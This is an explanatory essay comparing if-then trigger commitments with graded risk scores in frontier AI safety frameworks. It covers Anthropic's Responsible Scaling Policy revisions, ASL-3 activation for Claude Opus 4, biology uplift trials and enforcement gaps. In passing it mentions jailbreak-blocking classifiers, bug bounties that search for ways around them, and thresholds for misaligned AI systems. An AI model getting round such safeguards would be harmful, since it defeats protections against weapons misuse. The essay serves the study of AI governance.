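# Clear if-then commitments versus granular AI risk scoring

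## Triggers, risk scores and the policies that use them

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, publish policies called safety frameworks. These policies are meant to limit the severe harm the models could do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anyone who writes a safety framework, or a law that requires one, has to decide when a safety duty applies. An if-then commitment requires a stated response if a fixed condition, called the trigger, is met. The alternative is to tie the duty to a risk score, a graded or numerical estimate of risk that is finer than a few named levels. Most safety frameworks since 2023 have used triggers. In 2026 Anthropic, which published the first of these frameworks, moved much of its own policy towards written assessments of overall risk.

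In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a model called Heron and finds that it can guide a person with an undergraduate science degree through making a known biological weapon. Under an if-then commitment, this finding alone means that before release the developer must install filters that block weapons questions and tightly secure the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. These requirements apply regardless of how many people would want such help or whether a rival's model already gives it.

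Under a risk score the developer has more work to do. Suppose its analysts estimate that Heron, released without safeguards, would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, or 10 expected deaths a year. They think the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 100. Filters would cut all these figures by nine-tenths. If the limit is 5 expected deaths a year, a developer that goes by its best estimate can install the filters and skip the costly security work, because the estimate falls to 1, but a developer that goes by the top of its range cannot, because that figure is still 10 with the filters. If a rival already sells a model that gives the same help, Heron's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, may shrink to almost nothing.

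### What each system consists of

An if-then commitment has four parts: a condition, a way of measuring it, a response, and any exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked through a case much like Heron's in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The condition in that case, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is that the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

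Nobody can test whether a model would help amateurs release a pathogen by giving it to them and waiting to see. Developers mostly test the model on easier tasks instead, such as biology and chemistry questions, and argue that a model that fails these would also fail at the real task. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a model could do the real task. Karnofsky therefore allows for a buffer, so that the response begins when tests suggest a model is near the tripwire, before it is clearly past it.

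In Karnofsky's example, once the trigger is met, the developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined person from getting weapons advice from it, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. If the developer cannot meet both conditions, it should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

Karnofsky wrote no exceptions into that commitment, but real policies often have escape clauses, which let a developer relax a commitment, usually because competitors are not bound by it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise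 lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

A risk score has three parts: likelihood, severity and uncertainty. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of likelihood and severity. Severity can be a number of deaths, a sum of money or an event, such as a successful cyberattack. Likelihood and severity can be exact numbers, ranges or plain words, so a grid that runs from "unlikely" to "likely" along one side and from "minor" to "severe" along the other is a crude risk score. Some regulators outside AI use a curve instead of a single figure, with a maximum frequency for accidents that kill at least one person, a lower maximum for accidents that kill at least ten, and so on.

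Uncertainty is how far the estimate could be wrong. The outcome in Heron's case depended on it, so it is important for a rule to specify whether the best estimate or the pessimistic one counts. The range of possible error is wide for AI. Even Koessler and colleagues, who favour estimating risk, call the existing estimates highly unreliable.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold is a value, set in advance, beyond which a developer must take further action. Writers on AI policy distinguish three kinds of threshold by what each one measures.

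A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. The provider of a general-purpose model above that threshold must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Developers can easily count compute and forecast it early in a project, but it is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that algorithmic progress lets developers build high-risk systems with less compute than experts once thought necessary. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a small model that is dangerous and include a large one that is harmless.

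A capability threshold is a trigger that depends on what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model crosses one such threshold if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases such a model. Capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is, but a capability threshold doesn't account for how many people want to misuse the model or how well society can defend itself.

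A risk threshold is a trigger that depends on the estimated likelihood and size of harm. The standard examples come from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such thresholds, a common rule is that operators must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found no sign that any frontier AI company had set itself clear limits of this sort. Aviation regulators can draw on accident records and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, but AI developers have little of either, as the Frontier Model Forum observes.

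Compute is a rough proxy for capability, and capability is a better but still imperfect proxy for risk. Measurements become more relevant but harder to make as they move from compute to capability to risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

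### Fineness and force

Arguments about AI policy often confuse whether a measure is discrete or graded with whether its result binds the developer. A trigger need not be binding, though much of the appeal of triggers comes from the assumption that they are. A binding line is a limit whose consequence the developer may not waive, whatever else its assessment shows.

Numerical thresholds and estimates can be binding or advisory. Operators of US oil and gas facilities must observe risk thresholds, which are stricter where schools, hospitals or prisons are concerned. One of OpenAI's triggers also includes a number. If a model brings about a generation's worth of AI improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Koessler and colleagues, by contrast, want risk estimates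 to be one consideration among several in a release decision, and explicitly not to determine it.

Named levels vary in the same way. In the first version of its framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind named the capability levels that worried it but planned to choose safeguards case by case. Anthropic now lists capability thresholds and the safeguards it recommends to the whole industry for each one, but says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

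A policy can use a score to forbid something only if someone sets a cut-off, and a score with a cut-off is a type of trigger called a risk threshold. Supporters of the two systems therefore disagree less about numbers than about how much of a developer's duty should depend on a few conditions written in advance, and how much on a fuller assessment that someone must interpret at the time.

### Where if-then commitments came from

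METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first that September, calling it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Karnofsky helped with the early thinking and spent much of the following year privately encouraging companies to adopt if-then commitments, before making the public case in the Carnegie Endowment primer. His case was partly political. He argued that people who expected dangerous capabilities soon and people who expected them late or never could agree to the same commitment, since the sceptics would expect it to require little more than some testing.

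Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. These counts predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

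Lawmakers have since built on the frameworks without choosing between triggers and scores. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe the thresholds, which may have several tiers, that they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and may add risk estimates.

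### The names of the levels in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Earlier versions used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards, such as ASL-3, that a model's capabilities could make mandatory. Anthropic also promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Version 3.0 ended that commitment in February 2026. The thresholds now have descriptions instead of numbers: non-novel chemical or biological weapons production, novel chemical or biological weapons production, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. ASL-3 survives as a label for safeguards that Anthropic already has in place. For future models, Anthropic found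 a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall risk from its models and explains whether their benefits justify it.

OpenAI uses two risk levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI is to stop developing it until the company has specified what safeguards would be adequate. These rules date from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting them because they no longer fitted the systems it was building. The level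 names were still in use two weeks later, on September 1, when OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI keeps a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0, which METR described in December 2025, has three sets of them, for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. One level is "CBRN uplift level 1", where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if the help it gives to people with low to medium resources results in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is a measure of risk, so applying this capability threshold already requires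 a risk estimate.

### The two arguments

The case for if-then commitments rests on four premises.

1. An outsider can check whether a model meets a stated condition more easily than whether an estimate of its risk is correct.
2. A developer that has fixed its response in advance will find it harder to back out when the response becomes expensive.
3. A detailed score depends on many judgements. A developer that makes them has discretion, meaning room to decide what its obligation means or whether it applies, and can weaken its duty without openly breaking a promise.
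4. This discretion does more damage than the inaccuracy of a few coarse triggers.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that safety decisions become more ad hoc without thresholds set beforehand, which is close to the second premise. Anthropic acknowledges something like the third, that its more flexible approach creates a difficulty because developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is.

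The case for risk scores has four premises of its own.

5. Risk depends on much besides a model's capabilities, including who can use it, how well its safeguards work and what other models already offer.
6. A few fixed triggers therefore misstate risk. They put very different dangers on one level and nearly equal ones on different levels, and conditions written years ahead go out of date.
7. Developers and their reviewers can estimate risk finely enough for the extra detail to carry real information.
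8. The gain in accuracy is worth the added discretion, which publication and outside review can keep within bounds.

Only premises 4 and 8 contradict each other outright. The other six could all be true together.

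## Can an outsider tell when a trigger has been met?

In the Heron example, the developer already knew that its model could guide someone with a science degree through making a weapon. Real developers seldom know whether their models can do this. The case for if-then commitments assumes that outsiders, such as regulators, journalists and rival companies, can check whether a model meets a stated condition. If they can't, a developer can appear to keep its promise by denying that the condition holds.

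A condition is checkable if two informed outsiders with the same evidence would agree on whether it holds. The definition specifies the same evidence because outsiders usually have less than the developer. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), for example, leaves out proprietary information, details that could help attackers and some preliminary analysis. A law can solve that problem by giving inspectors the full file, but it can do much less if two inspectors read that file and reach opposite conclusions.

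A trigger can have a yes-or-no answer and still be one that an outsider can't judge reliably. Capability thresholds contain many words that are open to interpretation, like "seriously" in "the patient is seriously ill". That statement is either true or false, but two doctors with the same chart may disagree about it, even though they would agree about the patient's temperature, which is a graded quantity.

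### Compute, capability and the calendar

An outsider who knows a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on can easily work out roughly whether it exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so it is over the threshold. People may disagree about what to count, but lawmakers can settle most of these disputes in writing. The recitals of the AI Act, for example, include the computation used to generate synthetic training data. The main obstacle is that developers often don't publish their models' parameter and token counts.

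It is much harder for an outsider to tell when a capability threshold for weapons has been met. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Two experts could agree on everything the model did in testing and still disagree about whether the help was significant, or about what the person would have managed without the model. OpenAI removes some of that doubt by naming the tools of 2021 as its baseline, but its threshold still depends on "meaningful" help, which is no easier to measure than "significant" help.

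Even Anthropic worded the threshold inconsistently. In its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), from the same month as version 2.2, the threshold covers help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons. On a literal reading, a model that helps only with production meets this threshold but not the one in version 2.2.

A required action with a date is the easiest kind to check. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months and published the first on February 24, 2026, so anyone could tell whether it had missed the next deadline. Version 2.2 also had a calendar trigger, under which Anthropic had to consider full testing again once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. It counted in months because it could not measure how much those improvements added.

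Outsiders can check whether a developer has kept a promise of this kind. In 2023 Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that in May 2025 the company was treating a model as ASL-3 but had still not publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Nobody disputed that the public definition was missing, so the argument was about whether the promise still applied.

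### Why the easiest condition is often a poor proxy

Checkability corresponds roughly to what statisticians call reliability, the consistency of a measurement. Validity is a separate property, which is whether the measurement captures what matters. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, applied both ideas to the first version of Anthropic's policy. On this view, an AI Safety Level measures catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe directly. Evaluators might all assign a model the same level and still be wrong about its danger.

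More reliable triggers tend to be less valid. Operations and dates are easy to check because they belong to a process that the developer controls and records. Harm depends on people the developer has never met, the laboratories they can get into and how quickly a health service responds, so a condition closer to the harm has to include more things that nobody has recorded. A known cut-off also gives a developer an incentive to stop just short of it.

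Some conditions are both easy to check and closely tied to harm. "Someone has used this model in a biological attack" might be one. But a trigger like that comes too late to prevent the first attack.

Biology tests show the same problem on a smaller scale. "The model beats human experts on a virology test" is easy to check, and by early 2025 it was true of several models. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a researcher writing for METR (2026). Anthropic reported in its February 2026 Risk Report that all its models, including some it considered too weak to need ASL-3 safeguards, scored above the human expert average of 22.1% on one such test. The test would have been a clear trigger but would have given almost no information about which models were dangerous.

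A capability threshold is still easier to check than a risk score. Anyone who scores the risk of a biological attack has to assess the model's capabilities and also estimate how many people would try and how many would die. But this doesn't justify assuming that a capability threshold, the kind of trigger most developers use, is as easy to check as a speed limit.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call this the difference between rules and standards. In "Rules Versus Standards: An Economic Analysis" (1992), the Harvard legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, and a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. A ban on driving above 55 miles per hour is a rule, so a court only has to decide how fast the car was going. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, so the court must also decide what speed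 was excessive.

By this definition CBRN-3 is a standard, though it looks like a fixed line, because someone has to decide what "significantly" means after seeing the test results. Kaplow also separated when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, so a standard can be a single word and a rule can be long and complex. A scoring formula would be a rule if a regulator fixed every input and weight beforehand, however finely it graded risk.

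Rules cost more to write, because lawmakers have to study cases that may never arise. Standards cost more to use, because people must predict what a court will decide and the court must then work it out. Suppose a rule costs W_r to write and c_r each time someone follows or applies it, and a standard costs W_s and c_s. Over n cases, the rule is cheaper overall if

n(c_s − c_r) > W_r − W_s.

If a precise weapons threshold costs $5 million to develop and $100,000 per assessment, and a vague one costs $1 million to develop and $500,000 per assessment, the precise threshold recovers its extra development cost after ten assessments. Kaplow concluded that rules suit conduct that is frequent and similar from case to case, such as speeding, while standards suit conduct that is rare and varied. Rules have a further advantage if people can learn them easily, because more people will then know what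 the law requires before they act.

Frontier AI fits neither pattern neatly. A dozen developers put several models a year through similar tests, and that fair number of cases favours rules. But a rule also has to last long enough to justify the work of writing it. Anthropic published four versions of its policy, 3.0 to 3.3, between February 24 and May 26, 2026, and revised a weapons threshold in the last one.

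Kaplow's analysis also assumes that a court applies the standard. A voluntary safety framework has no court, so the developer decides afterwards what its own standard required. Courts can also wait for an accident and then rule on it, but waiting is little help if the accident could be a pandemic.

### How Anthropic activated ASL-3

The best-documented case of a developer trying to apply a capability threshold is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had judged that its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to need only the baseline ASL-2 safeguards. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, so Anthropic decided to have ASL-3 safeguards ready for its next leading model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

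The most direct test was a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it looked at.

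People without Claude scored 25% in the trial, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set its ASL-3 threshold for this test at 2.8 times the score without Claude, or 70%, so the measured result was below the threshold. But Anthropic gave the Opus 4 score a margin of 13 points either way, or 50% to 76%, so the trial could not show whether the model had met the threshold. All the participants also made critical errors in their plans.

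Other evidence was no more decisive. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned Opus 4 for three days and found that it substantially increased risk at certain steps in making a weapon, but also made mistakes that would stop many people from succeeding. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model was different in kind from any they had tried.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 because, it later said, it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic science training who tried to make CBRN weapons. It never concluded that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company as calling the step "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that the model was below the threshold. The weaker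 Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

The main new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of weapons information. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, or ways around these protections. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which would make such a large file slow to steal.

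Outsiders could not easily check this response either. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms that Anthropic used to collect human feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this access. Anthropic disclosed the gap after eleven months in one of its Risk Reports, which is the source of these figures.

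By February 2026 Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors posed. It didn't know how skilled a real attacker would be. Experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and can't easily write down. Anthropic could test its models only on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had found a more practical way to apply the threshold. It gave ASL-3 safeguards to any new model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4 on automated tests, and kept the expensive planning trials for less capable models whose status was in doubt. Kaplow observed that a court's first decision under a standard can make the standard more like a rule for later cases. Opus 4 became such a precedent. Checking whether a model is as capable as Opus 4 is much easier than checking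 whether it meets CBRN-3, but any mistake Anthropic may have made about Opus 4 carries over to later models.

### The laboratory trial

Someone who can write a plan for growing a virus may still be unable to grow it, so researchers need to put novices in a laboratory to find out whether AI helps with the practical work. In February 2026 Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time the year before and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy, mentioned a well-resourced randomised controlled trial whose results were still to come. Anthropic said the same day that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial with ambiguous results. Neither named the trial, but it was probably the one that *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had described six days earlier.

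Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They had no instructions and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Opus 4 series, with the safety classifiers off.

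The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

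Someone who thinks the risk is low can stop there, but someone who thinks it is high will point out that so few people finished that the trial had little chance of finding an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks after the fact, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

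Results also depend heavily on the kind of task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)*, access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. An evaluator who took "significantly help" to mean help with such problems could say that the models of the time had met the condition, while one who took it to mean finished laboratory work could say that they had not.

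More evidence brings people closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range once they had seen the laboratory results and one another's forecasts. That is encouraging for anyone trying to check whether a trigger has been met, though a narrower range of forecasts is not agreement on a yes-or-no question. The same forecasters thought that a fivefold improvement from AI in a future trial would correspond to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Even after a decisive trial of the capability, estimating the risk would take a good deal more work.

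It would also need to be faster, because the trial took longer to run and report than a top model stays in the lead. The experiment ended in August 2025 and the paper came out the following February, when Anthropic's most capable model was Opus 4.6.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky had once imagined that a model would cross a single line, after which its developer could tell the world that its systems were dangerous. Instead, in the months after May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, but it also lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this in-between state the "grey zone". He thinks it may be vast and expects developers to be in it for a long time.

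Anthropic describes a similar "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but it is less persuasive when it is unsure whether its own model has reached one.

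This is a serious problem for a trigger that requires proof of danger, since the proof may not arrive until after an attack. It is less of a problem if the trigger is a failure to rule danger out. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already worked this way. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold. Kasirzadeh also favours putting the burden of proof on the developer at the higher safety levels, even if this significantly slows deployment.

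Writing the trigger this way doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check it. Two outsiders may disagree about whether a developer's argument for safety is good enough, just as they may disagree about whether help is significant. Naming a test and a passing score would help, but only if the developer has to accept the result. Anthropic had such a score for AI research. If a model scored below 0.6 on one set of research tasks, that ruled out its being equal to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, but Anthropic still concluded that the model was not at that level, citing a survey of 16 of its technical staff, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months. Anthropic may well have been right, but outsiders could not repeat the survey, though they could check the score. METR (2026), which reviewed the February Risk Report with access to non-public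 material, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion on automated research. A later threshold for the acceleration of AI progress led to an open dispute.

A trigger that applies whenever a developer can't rule out danger also covers harmless models. Suppose a developer builds ten models, one of which can help a novice make a weapon, and its tests can clear only four of the ten. A trigger that requires proof of danger may never apply to any of them, while one that requires only a failure to rule it out would put safeguards on the dangerous model and on five that don't need them. As models improve and pass all the quick tests, the number that a developer can clear falls towards zero, and the trigger ends up applying to nearly every new frontier model.

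For ASL-3, such mistakes were tolerable. The classifiers add to computing costs and sometimes block legitimate questions, so Anthropic has had to vet users who need exemptions, including up to 10,000 for one life sciences company. The work also took staff away from other projects. Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak on these topics, but is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Overall, Anthropic judges that it could put ASL-3 in place on its own without an unreasonable burden.

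Under version 2.2, a model that crossed a higher threshold by being able to substantially help a state weapons programme would probably have needed protection against theft by other states. The research organisation RAND has described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". If a policy responds to unresolved doubt by requiring security that nobody can yet build, the developer has to stop, perhaps for years, while it can't convince its competitors that there is a reason to stop. Karnofsky thinks that a company pausing alone in the grey zone would mostly look as if it were crying wolf. If he is right about how long the grey zone lasts, a policy's requirements for a developer that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous will matter more than the exact threshold.

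## What makes a developer keep its commitment

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four instances in which it had not met the letter of the policy. In one, it finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the testing interval to six months so that its teams would not rush. Missing the deadline had no consequences for the company, even though a missed deadline is among the easiest breaches to check.

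A commitment is enforceable if someone can make breaking it cost the developer more than keeping it. But a developer can usually get out of a promise without openly breaking it, so the strength of the commitment depends on the cheapest way out. Suppose Heron's developer has promised to secure the model's weights before release, and the work would cost it $2 billion in delay. Openly breaking the promise would cost $5 billion in lost customers and staff, but rewriting it beforehand would cost only $500 million in bad publicity. A developer that cares only about money would rewrite the promise, even if an open breach cost $50 billion.

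### Who could hold a developer to its word

Courts can enforce a safety framework if a law or contract requires the developer to follow it. California and the EU now have such laws, but with large gaps. Contracts have mattered less so far, because publishing a framework doesn't give anyone a contract to sue under unless a customer or an investor writes its terms into an agreement.

Anthropic's board has to approve any change to the company's policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board approved the removal of the pause commitment in February 2026. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewer. The trust can't use either power to block a weaker policy.

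Employees see evidence that outsiders lack. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company has promised to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. But they can only report a departure from the policy as the company interprets it. Version 2.2 of the policy left unintended ambiguities to the judgement of Anthropic's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

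The main penalty for breaking a voluntary policy is then damage to the company's reputation. Karnofsky says the original plan relied only on companies wanting to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly associated with safety, not on ironclad promises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likewise writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the enforcement mechanism was that people would get mad.

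Public anger is an imprecise way to enforce safety commitments. If the public punishes only broken promises, a company can protect itself by making none. One reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that critics were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which in this reader's view laughed at the idea of safety.

### Amending, escaping and not declaring

Anthropic has always kept the right to amend its policy, and it loosened the policy twice in the weeks before it first applied ASL-3. On March 31, 2025, it dropped its commitment to define each safety level's tests in advance, explaining that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into numbered levels. On May 14, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders", people inside the company who can get access to the systems that process the weights.

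No outsider had the power to insist on the older wording, though Anthropic's reasons for changing it may well have been sound. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons advice came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger.

If a developer's policy has an escape clause, the developer can depart from its commitment without amending the policy. When METR proposed if-then policies in 2023, it wanted any developer that used an escape clause to tell its staff, its board and the state that its scaling was no longer safe. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first escape clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent.

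The second version of the policy had a wider clause. Anthropic could now lower its own requirements if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The policy's justification for lowering the requirements was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Every developer in a close race can make this argument from marginal risk. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, although together they create all of the danger.

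The least visible way for a developer to avoid its commitment is to conclude that the trigger has not been met. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it had been. When the evidence is as unclear as it was for Opus 4, outsiders cannot tell whether such a conclusion is honest or just convenient.

### How version 3.0 replaced version 2.2

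Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. Anthropic could use stopgap measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no stopgap was good enough, it had to withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to rarely need the harsher measures, but it described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

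Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026 without that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could help an expert team make new and far deadlier biological weapons, for example, the company plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding, because it asks developers to make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing its weights would make such a team significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security close to the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to stop theft by states.

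The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem. If one developer stops to put safeguards in place while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, it also blamed unclear thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level requirements that one company might be unable to meet alone. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

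Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for its future safeguards. It grades its own progress on these goals and does not regard them as hard commitments. One goal was to develop, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed on October 6, 2026. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it, but missing a goal does not oblige it to delay a model.

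The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors. One applies while Anthropic has a clear lead. The other applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more expensive, though not necessarily to delay for it.

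Neither promise to delay applies in a close race where one rival is careless. Anthropic cited this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy.

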